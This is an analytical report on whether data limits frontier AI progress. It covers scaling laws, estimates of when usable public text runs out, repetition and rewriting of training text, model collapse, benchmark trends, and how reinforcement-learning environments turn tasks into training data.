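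*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, moved up and down, showed no trend or got worse. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Krajewski and colleagues, who chose popular benchmarks and fitted their formula only to models that already scored at least five points above chance. That leaves out many of the cases where a sudden jump would cause trouble.

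The more serious problem for the argument from data is that the link between loss and scores changes with the training text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 saved versions of models, changing one ingredient at a time, and measured each one's loss on general text and on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training text substantially shifted the relation between the two losses, while changing the model's size or even its basic design hardly affected it. Two models with the same loss on web pages can therefore differ in ability if they were trained on different text.

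The text researchers use to measure the loss also matters. In one comparison by Lourie and colleagues, measuring the loss on program code instead of web pages reversed which of two training collections looked better for answering questions in a conversation. A developer who added company records to the training data could see almost no change in loss on web text while the model became much better at office work, or see the loss fall without the model getting better at that work.

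Training small models can help predict which data will be best for a larger one, but only for some abilities. *DataDecide* (2025) compares models of 14 sizes trained on 25 collections of text. The best collection could be predicted with little compute for MMLU and a test of school science, but was hard to predict at any size for a test of social common sense.

### What a token count leaves out

The D in the scaling law gives equal weight to a spam page and a textbook page. Developers favor the textbook page, and for most training budgets they are right to. In one experiment in *FLUX* (2026), a collection filtered only by web address and language had 71% more tokens than a more strictly filtered one, but models trained on it scored 2.64 percentage points lower on average.

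The best filter depends on how much compute is available. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. One standard set of filters, RefinedWeb, kept 13% of the tokens, and a stricter one, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%, or about 14 million. They then trained models of different sizes on repeated passes over each version and over the unfiltered sample, and measured the loss on three other collections of fairly clean text.

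With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With models of at least 330 million parameters and long enough training, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions. It reached the lowest loss, 3.37, with a billion parameters. Large models even improved when the researchers added pages whose words they had shuffled at random. Small models seem to waste capacity on bad text, while large ones can learn from the useful parts.

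The experiment shows that strict filtering throws away variety, which hurts a model once it has learned most of what it can from the remaining text. This isn't a reason for developers to stop filtering now. The researchers extrapolate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat its RefinedWeb version at about 10^30 FLOP, more than a million times the compute used for Gopher.

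*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a setting closer to that of company records, where a small amount of valuable text is mixed with a large amount of ordinary text. In one experiment, the valuable text was the part of a web collection that a quality classifier ranked highest. The top 1% came to 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, models that used the top 1% had a loss of 2.80, worse than the 2.33 of models that used the top 10%. The models were tested on the same text that had served as the classifier's examples of good writing, so the top 1% should have had the advantage. It did worse because it was so small that the models had to repeat it too often.

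Their scaling law replaces the plain token count with an effective amount of data. Leaving aside the discount for repeated text, it is

D_eff = D_generic + τ × D_target

where τ is the number of ordinary tokens that one token of the valuable text is worth. If a developer adds a trillion tokens of company records to 15 trillion tokens of web text, the records match a doubling of the data only if τ is 15. The value of τ also depends on the test. Sedova and colleagues fit their law to the loss on the same kind of text as the valuable data, such as German or mathematics, and they did not study company records.

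## What happens when public text runs short

The argument from data also depends on public text being limited. At recent growth rates, the largest training runs would exhaust the usable supply between about 2028 and 2030, well before December 2031. Most known remedies for a shortage are public, but some replace text with huge amounts of computation, and those help developers with more computing power most.

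### How much usable text there is

The standard estimate comes from the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, worked it out in four steps:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each gives a median of 510 trillion.
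3. Much of this text is too poor to be worth training on. Filtering experiments suggested that developers could use 10% to 40% of it.
4. Developers can train on the same text more than once, which the researchers treated as having up to five times as much.

Epoch AI estimates the total at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This includes repeats, which Epoch AI says raised its estimate by a factor of two to five, so the distinct text comes to roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

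To find out when developers would use it all, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of the largest training sets. One continued the historical growth rate, 2.4 times a year, from about 10 trillion tokens. The other started from a forecast of training compute, C. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so the best number of tokens is

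D = √(20C / 6)

The median date for using all the public text was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The largest training run would by then take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, for which the formula gives about 410 trillion tokens. The text runs out sooner if developers train smaller models on more text than the formula gives, as many do because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the formula's ratio of text to model size, it runs out in 2027.

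When demand more than doubles every year, extra text doesn't last long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding everything people write on social media and in messaging apps would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The earlier forecast, and what developers use now

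An earlier forecast by much of the same team was wrong. In November 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and that low-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

The team's mistake was mainly to underestimate the supply of high-quality text. They had put it at about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 passed that figure in April 2024 with 15 trillion. The team had assumed that about half of the supply would come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Experiments also showed that developers could repeat text without much harm.

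The 2028 date could be wrong too, because it also depends on a judgement about which text is good enough. Mohri and colleagues found in small experiments that models can learn from unfiltered pages. If that holds for large models, there is more usable text than currently estimated.

The table shows how many tokens some developers have used in pretraining. The figures up to February 2026 come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal website that quotes developers' reports. The later figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Microsoft (2026), the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

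| Model | Date | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, closed) | June 2026 | 30 |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | about 12 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 |

None of these is close to 300 trillion, and the totals have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. At the forecast's rate of 2.4 times a year, a training set of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have grown to nearly 60 trillion by 2026. DeepSeek's training sets grew about 1.8 times a year, from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 in December 2024 to 33 trillion for V4-Pro. If the largest runs grew from 33 trillion at that rate, they would reach 300 trillion around the start of 2030, or in late 2028 at 2.4 times a year.

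The totals are only a rough guide to how much public text frontier models use. Some include synthetic text, and developers split text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would count as more than 15 trillion under other developers' methods. The leading closed developers mostly don't publish their totals. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but gives no source. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says it trained M3 on over 100 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026), but that total includes images and video.

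The developer with the largest training runs, presumably a closed one, would probably run short of public text first. The score gap would then shrink while open developers still had unused text. The lag in months would change later, as it does when the frontier speeds up. It would shrink only if open developers passed the point where the frontier had slowed and slowed less than the frontier did.

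Developers could still make progress after running out of new text by training larger models on the text they had. Epoch AI estimates that this could deliver gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. More text may also add little by then. With Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, unlimited text beyond 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.03, or 0.01 with the refitted constants. But training larger models takes more computing power, so this approach favours the developers who have it.

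### Repeating text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2023, which Lovelace and colleagues describe. It treats a repeated token as a fresh one that is worth less with each pass:

D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Suppose R* is 15 and a developer has 10 trillion distinct tokens. Four passes in total are worth about 37 trillion fresh tokens, and sixteen are worth about 105 trillion. However many passes the developer makes, they are never worth more than 160 trillion.

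Training a model on the same text too many times makes it worse, because it memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. This is called overfitting. In this formula, though, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 work fitted the formula without most of the runs in which overfitting occurred.

Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is

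L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

The first three terms are those of the ordinary scaling law, with repeated tokens counted the same as new ones. The last term is the penalty, and P is a constant fitted to the training runs. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per distinct token, so it is largest for large models trained on little text. The researchers fitted the law to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 passes.

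They then tested whether the law gives better advice. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP to spend, each formula recommends a different model size and number of passes. They trained all three models:

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

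The new law also gave the best result in two tests with less compute. So a developer with plenty of compute and little text should train a larger model for fewer passes.

Today's largest models are far from the conditions in which repetition does the most damage. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had 4.4 parameters per distinct token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 0.05. Under the simplest version of the law, an extra pass over the data would do about a ninetieth as much damage to V4-Pro as to the smaller model. This estimate extrapolates a long way from small models, but it suggests that frontier developers could repeat their text a few times with little harm. Some already repeat part of it. The developers of Solar Open 2 trained it on 10 trillion tokens, filtered the same collection more strictly, and then trained it for another trillion tokens on what was left.

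Any developer can train on the same text repeatedly, but five passes take about five times the compute of one. Open and closed developers with the same text and budget would gain equally from repetition, and a closed developer with a larger budget could afford more passes or a larger model.

### Using computing power in place of text

Developers can get more out of repeated text by making it harder for the model to memorise. The usual tool is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the standard amount cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

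Xu and colleagues found a similarly large effect in models trained on 100 million distinct tokens. For a model with 257 million parameters, stronger weight decay and retuned training settings lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They then also trained the models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss further at every size they tried, by 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that hiding tokens helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. It also takes more compute, because the model has to process each passage twice.

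Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With standard settings, making models larger eventually hurt performance, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they raised weight decay to as much as about 30 times the usual value, performance kept improving as models grew. From that trend, they estimated a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

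Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble, worked better still. The models learn somewhat different things from the same text, even though they differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimated the 5.17-fold saving in text for the full recipe, which keeps increasing both the size and the number of models.

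Users would not have to run the whole ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and the single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. In another test, they continued training existing models on mathematical text. An ensemble that used 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to the largest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 165,000 times as many tokens as the main experiment used. Training at that scale would also take an enormous amount of compute. The largest single model in the experiment had 7 parameters per token of text and made eight passes over the text. At the same proportions, a model with 30 trillion tokens of text would have 210 trillion parameters and need about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That is roughly 30,000 times the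 compute used to pretrain V4-Pro, counting only the 49 billion parameters V4-Pro uses for each token, and it would train only one member of the ensemble.

Developers could use part of the recipe, such as stronger weight decay, at little extra cost. The paper is public, so that part helps open developers as much as closed ones. But only developers who can afford very large models and ensembles get the gains from them, even if every developer knows how they work.

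The resulting advantage might still be small. Suppose an open and a closed developer each have 100 trillion distinct tokens, and only the closed one can afford the whole recipe. If the 5.17-fold saving held at that scale, the closed model's loss would be lower by about 0.016 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, or 0.007 with the refitted ones. Either developer would gain about as much by going from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens. The difference between the two models would disappear if both developers could afford the recipe.

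### Rewriting text

Models can also produce new training text. Most commonly, a developer gives a model a web page and asks it to rewrite the page in another form, such as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. The new version keeps much of the content, so a model can train on the same material again in different words.

Rewriting is already common. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, Arcee's Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the collection. But Microsoft chose to leave synthetic text out of the pretraining data for its closed model MAI-Thinking-1, so a large developer can still do without it.

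In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) estimated the best share of rewritten text in training data. They first studied the case where human text was plentiful and a small open-weight model, SmolLM2-1.7B, did the rewriting. They trained models on eleven shares of rewritten text, from 0% to 100%, and fitted a scaling law that also counts the compute used for rewriting. The best share grew with the compute budget. For general web text, it was under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the law predicted 32% at 10^22 FLOP.

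To test the prediction, they trained four models with 22 billion parameters at the larger budget, using 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text. The model with 32% did best, with a loss of 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on human text. An earlier law by Qin and colleagues had projected that rewriting would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

The 22-billion-parameter model also did better than SmolLM2-1.7B, which rewrote its training text, on 10 of 16 collections of general text, although its average across all 16 was slightly worse. It used about a tenth of the training compute. So the rewriting model's ability doesn't set a firm limit on how capable a model trained on its rewrites can become.

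For mathematics and code, the best share rose to 100%. This probably overstates what rewriting does, because SmolLM2-1.7B had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained. Its rewrites could therefore pass on knowledge the original pages lacked, which makes this partly distillation.

A second set of experiments mostly removed that advantage. Roberts and colleagues took 5 billion tokens of human text and trained a rewriter on that text alone, with the same number of parameters as the model that would train on its rewrites. The only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, which they used to teach the rewriter to follow its instructions. Models trained only on the human text began to overfit when they had enough compute for more than three passes over it. Adding rewrites lowered the loss at every model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For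 the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with compute for three passes to 71% with compute for 24.

The benefit of rewriting varied. On question answering, human text alone was better until the compute budget exceeded six passes over that text. The gains were also smaller with a different web collection, so rewriting may help less when the original text is already good.

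Rewriting gives developers with more compute less of an advantage than ensembles do. With a rewriter of N_r parameters and a share S of rewritten text, Roberts and colleagues put the total compute at

C = 6ND + 4 × N_r × S × D

Earlier work found that making a rewriter larger than about 3 billion parameters brings little further benefit. If a rewriter of that size had produced 32% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text, it would have added only about 1% to the model's pretraining compute, which even smaller developers could manage. A rewriter as large as the model it supplies would add much more. If it produced 71% of the training text, it would increase pretraining compute by nearly half.

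Developers can also use text that others have already rewritten. Nvidia used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to rewrite web pages for its Nemotron-3 Nano model. Nvidia also publishes large collections of training text under the Nemotron name, and these collections supplied about 70% of the pretraining data for Motif 3. Every developer can train on a published collection, so it should not widen the lag or the score gap.

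### Model collapse

Training on text from models can also make new models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each new model learns from the output of the one before. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the models gradually lose information about the original human text, and their output becomes more uniform and less realistic. Researchers call this model collapse.

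Rare material is especially likely to be lost when models train on other models' output. If a fact appears on one in 10,000 pages, and a model writes 10,000 new pages that each have the same chance of containing it, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. A model that learns only from those pages cannot recover what they left out, and each further generation loses more.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. The rare fact then stays in the training data even if the synthetic pages omit it. The two results are compatible because they describe different ways of building a training set. Developers normally keep their human text, so Gerstgrasser's setup is closer to what they do.

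Roberts and colleagues' results fit this. The 22-billion-parameter model trained on 32% rewritten text did better on general web text than the one trained only on rewrites. Each rewrite started from a human document, which should preserve more of the original variety than letting a model write freely. But they tested only one round of rewriting, and collapse builds up over several rounds.

Developers have less control over the synthetic text that other people put on the web. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, and Roberts and colleagues used only pages collected before 2023 to limit model-written text. Open developers can also use older pages, because archives of them are public. As models write more of the web, new human writing may become harder to identify, which would make text known to come from people more valuable.

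## Whether scaling has kept paying off in the strongest models

On the ECI, the strongest models have improved more than twice as fast since September 2024 as they did before. Over the same period, developers used more computing power, more and better text, and better methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from extra data. The gains from adding pretraining text look real but modest, while training after pretraining has more clearly produced large gains.

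### The claim that pretraining had stalled

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He was perhaps the most influential advocate of training larger models on more data, and *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, an essay published the next day, treated his change of mind as important news. In December he explained why at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He said computing power was still growing but there was only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel that developers had used up.

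He was early about the supply of text, since DeepSeek's training sets have more than doubled since then and are still far smaller than the usable stock of public text. Headlines at the time also reported that the gains had flattened, and that companies no longer saw enough return from larger pretraining runs. The reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster.

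GPT-4.5 looks better on the ECI. (Epoch AI recalculates the index as results come in, so these September 2026 scores differ slightly from those it published in May.) It scored 137.6, about 8 points more than the GPT-4o version from three months earlier. That was the highest score yet for a model other than a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. But OpenAI's own reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 in December, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 had reached 139.7 in January. On this index, OpenAI's large investment in pretraining gave it no lead over open models.

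Epoch AI's scores also show that progress in ordinary models was speeding up when the headlines appeared. The best of them gained almost nothing between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so the flat first year may be partly noise, but there is no sign of a stall in late 2024. GPT-4.5 disappointed people mainly because reasoning models had turned out to be a better use of the money. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, scored 150 with less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on later training of a smaller model.

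### Faster progress since reasoning models

Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the scores of record-setting non-reasoning models, which rose by 6 points a year, and another to those of record-setting reasoning models, which rose by 14. If open models stay six months behind closed ones, the faster rise alone widens the score gap between them from 3 points to 7. The reasoning line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicted a score of 165.8 for mid-September. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166, so progress had not slowed two years after the first reasoning models.

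The speed-up may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. All three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. On the fourth, WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code, without tools, and progress followed a single straight line. But that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily go undetected.

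The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. Within a few months, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more computing power for each answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the change on the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. That fits the strong final year of the ordinary models.

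Part of the dispute is about what "paying off" means. The best models' scores rise by a roughly constant number of points each year, while the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scaling has paid off in that the gains continue, but each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the last.

### The return to larger pretraining runs

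Several developers went back to larger pretraining runs in 2026. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes the case Moonshot made for this in its public report on Kimi K3. For two years, open developers had improved their later training quickly but kept most models at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected that continuing this way would make their models increasingly alike and keep widening the gap to the best closed models. K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2 and uses 104 billion of them for each token, compared with K2's 32 billion. It scored 157.3 on the ECI, 6 points more than Kimi K2.6 had three months earlier. Moonshot's previous gains were all smaller, but K3 also had a new architecture and much more elaborate later training, so its size may not explain the whole gain.

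The evidence for closed models is more indirect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that leap, includes a guess that it came largely from more or better pretraining, with about 10^27 FLOP in total, nearly 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The guess is based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power, not on anything the company disclosed about the run. If the leap came from moving to a larger class of model, it may have been a one-off, followed by slower progress.

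These decisions show that well-informed developers still expected pretraining to be worthwhile. Developers can spend extra compute on a larger model instead of more text, so we can't conclude that more text was the reason.

### Text, computing power and scores

The table covers models whose developers disclose enough to estimate both the amount of training text and the compute. Their training compute is about 6 FLOP per token for each active parameter (a parameter the model uses to process that token). For Kimi K2.5, we instead infer the number of tokens from Epoch AI's compute estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies at most about 30 trillion tokens if the model kept K2's 32 billion active parameters.

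| Model | Released | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | about 15 | 36 | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 3.3 | 133.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 4.8 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 140.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | about 30 | 5.8 | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | 9.7 | 149.2 |

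The number of training tokens is a poor predictor of a model's scores, even though training sets roughly doubled in two years and scores rose by 20 points. DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B with about the same amount of text and an eleventh of the compute. Kimi K2 matched Qwen3 with less than half the text.

A comparison between two DeepSeek models seems to give more support to the idea that training on more text still helps. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller V4-Flash beat the older V3.2 on most benchmarks when DeepSeek tested both before post-training. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters, but it trained on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. It probably needed less compute, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP against Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2. DeepSeek had also changed the architecture and the training algorithm, so the extra text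 can explain only part of the improvement.

### Dividing progress between compute and everything else

Researchers usually split progress into two parts. One is growth in training compute. The other is software progress, which covers anything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, including better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the second part with the formula

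C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is a constant that sets how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the developer's software. The fitted value of k is 0.168, and among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore have kept C constant while dividing F each year by

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If compute also grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln(5) ≈ 0.27 to capability each year, slightly less than the 0.30 from software. Compute's share of the total depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. It would be 59% if the compute needed for a fixed capability fell threefold a year, and 41% if it fell tenfold.

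Estimates of that fall vary widely. Anson Ho collected many of them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and added his own best guess, which includes later training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate based on the price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

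| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Prices of open-weight models | Fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
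| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each score | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted) | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because few developers disclose their training compute, so some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Ho also notes that his 2024 study assumed every developer had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho's guess of tenfold is a reasonable central figure, but threefold would not be surprising.

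MIRI's figure is high partly because it tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute, which is often a follower repeating what a leader has already done. Open developers are in a similar position. Suppose an open developer has a tenth of a closed developer's compute and learns of every improvement immediately. It would need about 15 months to match a given closed model if the required compute fell sixfold a year, but about 7 months if it fell 60-fold. A lag of four to six months would be hard to explain at the slower rate, unless open developers have more than a tenth of the compute or get help from closed models.

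### Better data counted as better method

Much of this software progress may come from better data. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, V3 would have been about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Following an argument by Beren Millidge, he suggests that most of the improvement comes from data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Ho adds that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain.

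*K2-Horizon* illustrates how far the contents of training data have changed. Ordinary web and question-answering text makes up about a quarter of its published collection by size. The rest is mostly worked mathematics, reasoning about code, planning, games and rewritten text.

Ho is not fully convinced by the data explanation, because some studies try to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. Another explanation is that a few methods help more as models grow, so growth in compute would show up as software progress even without any new inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and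 the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23.

In that account, most of the gain comes from the Transformer and from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train smaller models on more text. So one of the largest improvements in method was to use more data.

Moonshot's own figures allow a rough check on how much of the progress data could explain. Moonshot reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier, and its published explanation is mostly about architecture and training. If overall software progress was sixfold to tenfold that year, better data and later training would have to supply a further factor of 2.4 to 4, which is half or more of the total on a logarithmic scale. This compares one developer's measurement with a very uncertain average, but the result is consistent with Ho's view that data matters a great deal.

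### Why nobody can isolate the effect of data

Data falls under both compute and software in the usual split. The amount of data counts as compute, because training on more text takes more compute, while its quality counts as software. A more precise estimate of the contribution of compute or software would still not show how much data contributes.

Outsiders also lack the figures they would need to judge whether scaling still improves the strongest models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights against 24 requirements on pretraining. Of the 27 that were open-weight but not fully open-source, 23 gave the size of the training data, but none gave an adequate breakdown by subject. Only two of the 41 met the requirement for disclosing the compute used in the final training run. Disclosure is not clearly improving. DeepSeek's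 score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases, and Meta broke down Llama 1's training data by named source but did not do so for later versions.

Closed developers reveal even less, and mostly don't publish token counts or data mixtures. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP but labels the figure speculative, and it lists no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A clean test of what data contributes would involve training the same large model several times on different amounts of text. The published experiments of this kind use models far smaller than frontier models.

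### How much more data still brings

DeepSeek's models give a rough upper estimate of the gain from extra pretraining text. Between V3 and V4-Pro, released 16 months apart, tokens grew 2.2-fold and training compute threefold. If software also improved sixfold a year, effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) grew about 32-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the extra tokens account for a little under a quarter of that growth. V4-Pro scored 16 points more than V3, so about 4 of those points would come from the extra text, or roughly three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The estimate would be about 5 points if software improved threefold a year, and about 3 if it improved tenfold.

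The true figure is probably lower, because the calculation counts all the compute spent on processing text as part of the text's contribution, and that compute improves a model less when the model does not also grow. A lower figure fits the small gains that the scaling laws predict. More text probably still improves the strongest models, but a closed developer with twice as much text as its open rivals would score a few points higher at most and lead by perhaps a month or two.

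Further training of the same pretrained model has produced larger gains. DeepSeek-R1 came out less than four weeks after V3, the model it started from, and scored 6.6 points higher. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 5.5 points higher than the original K2. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the one that reasons before answering scored 5.7 points higher than the one that answers directly. Each gain equals about five months of recent frontier progress.

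Some of those gains come from letting the model write more before it answers, and none of the comparisons shows how much larger the gains would be with twice as many training tasks. All three models are open-weight, so the technique alone gives closed developers no lasting advantage. They would need tasks that others cannot get, but the gains measured so far are mostly in mathematics and programming, where anyone can build tasks with answers that a program can check.

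## Training on tasks and expert work

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training text by attempting tasks, so the scarce inputs a developer has to collect are good tasks and reliable ways to score them. With longer training on the same tasks, scores eventually stop improving. New kinds of tasks raise scores further, but mostly on similar work. If closed developers had tasks that others lacked, the score gap would probably widen first in particular kinds of work.

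### How a training environment produces data

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. They distinguish environments from tasks. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the files or simulated application those actions affect. A task is a request plus a grader that scores the result. For example, a copy of Excel is an environment that might support hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region that matches a reference table.

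Suppose an invoicing program has a bug that applies discounts twice. A developer can turn the bug into training data like this:

1. Put the faulty program in an isolated container, with the tools needed to run it.
2. Write a request that describes the problem, and use the program's test suite as the grader. One test fails because of the bug.
3. Have the model make 16 separate attempts. In each, it reads files, edits code and runs the program until it decides that it has finished.
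4. Run the tests on each result. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. Adjust the weights so that the steps in the better attempts become more likely and the steps in the worse ones less likely.

In a widely used method, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt's score r compares with the average of its group:

A = r − average(r)

If four of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so A is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from them.

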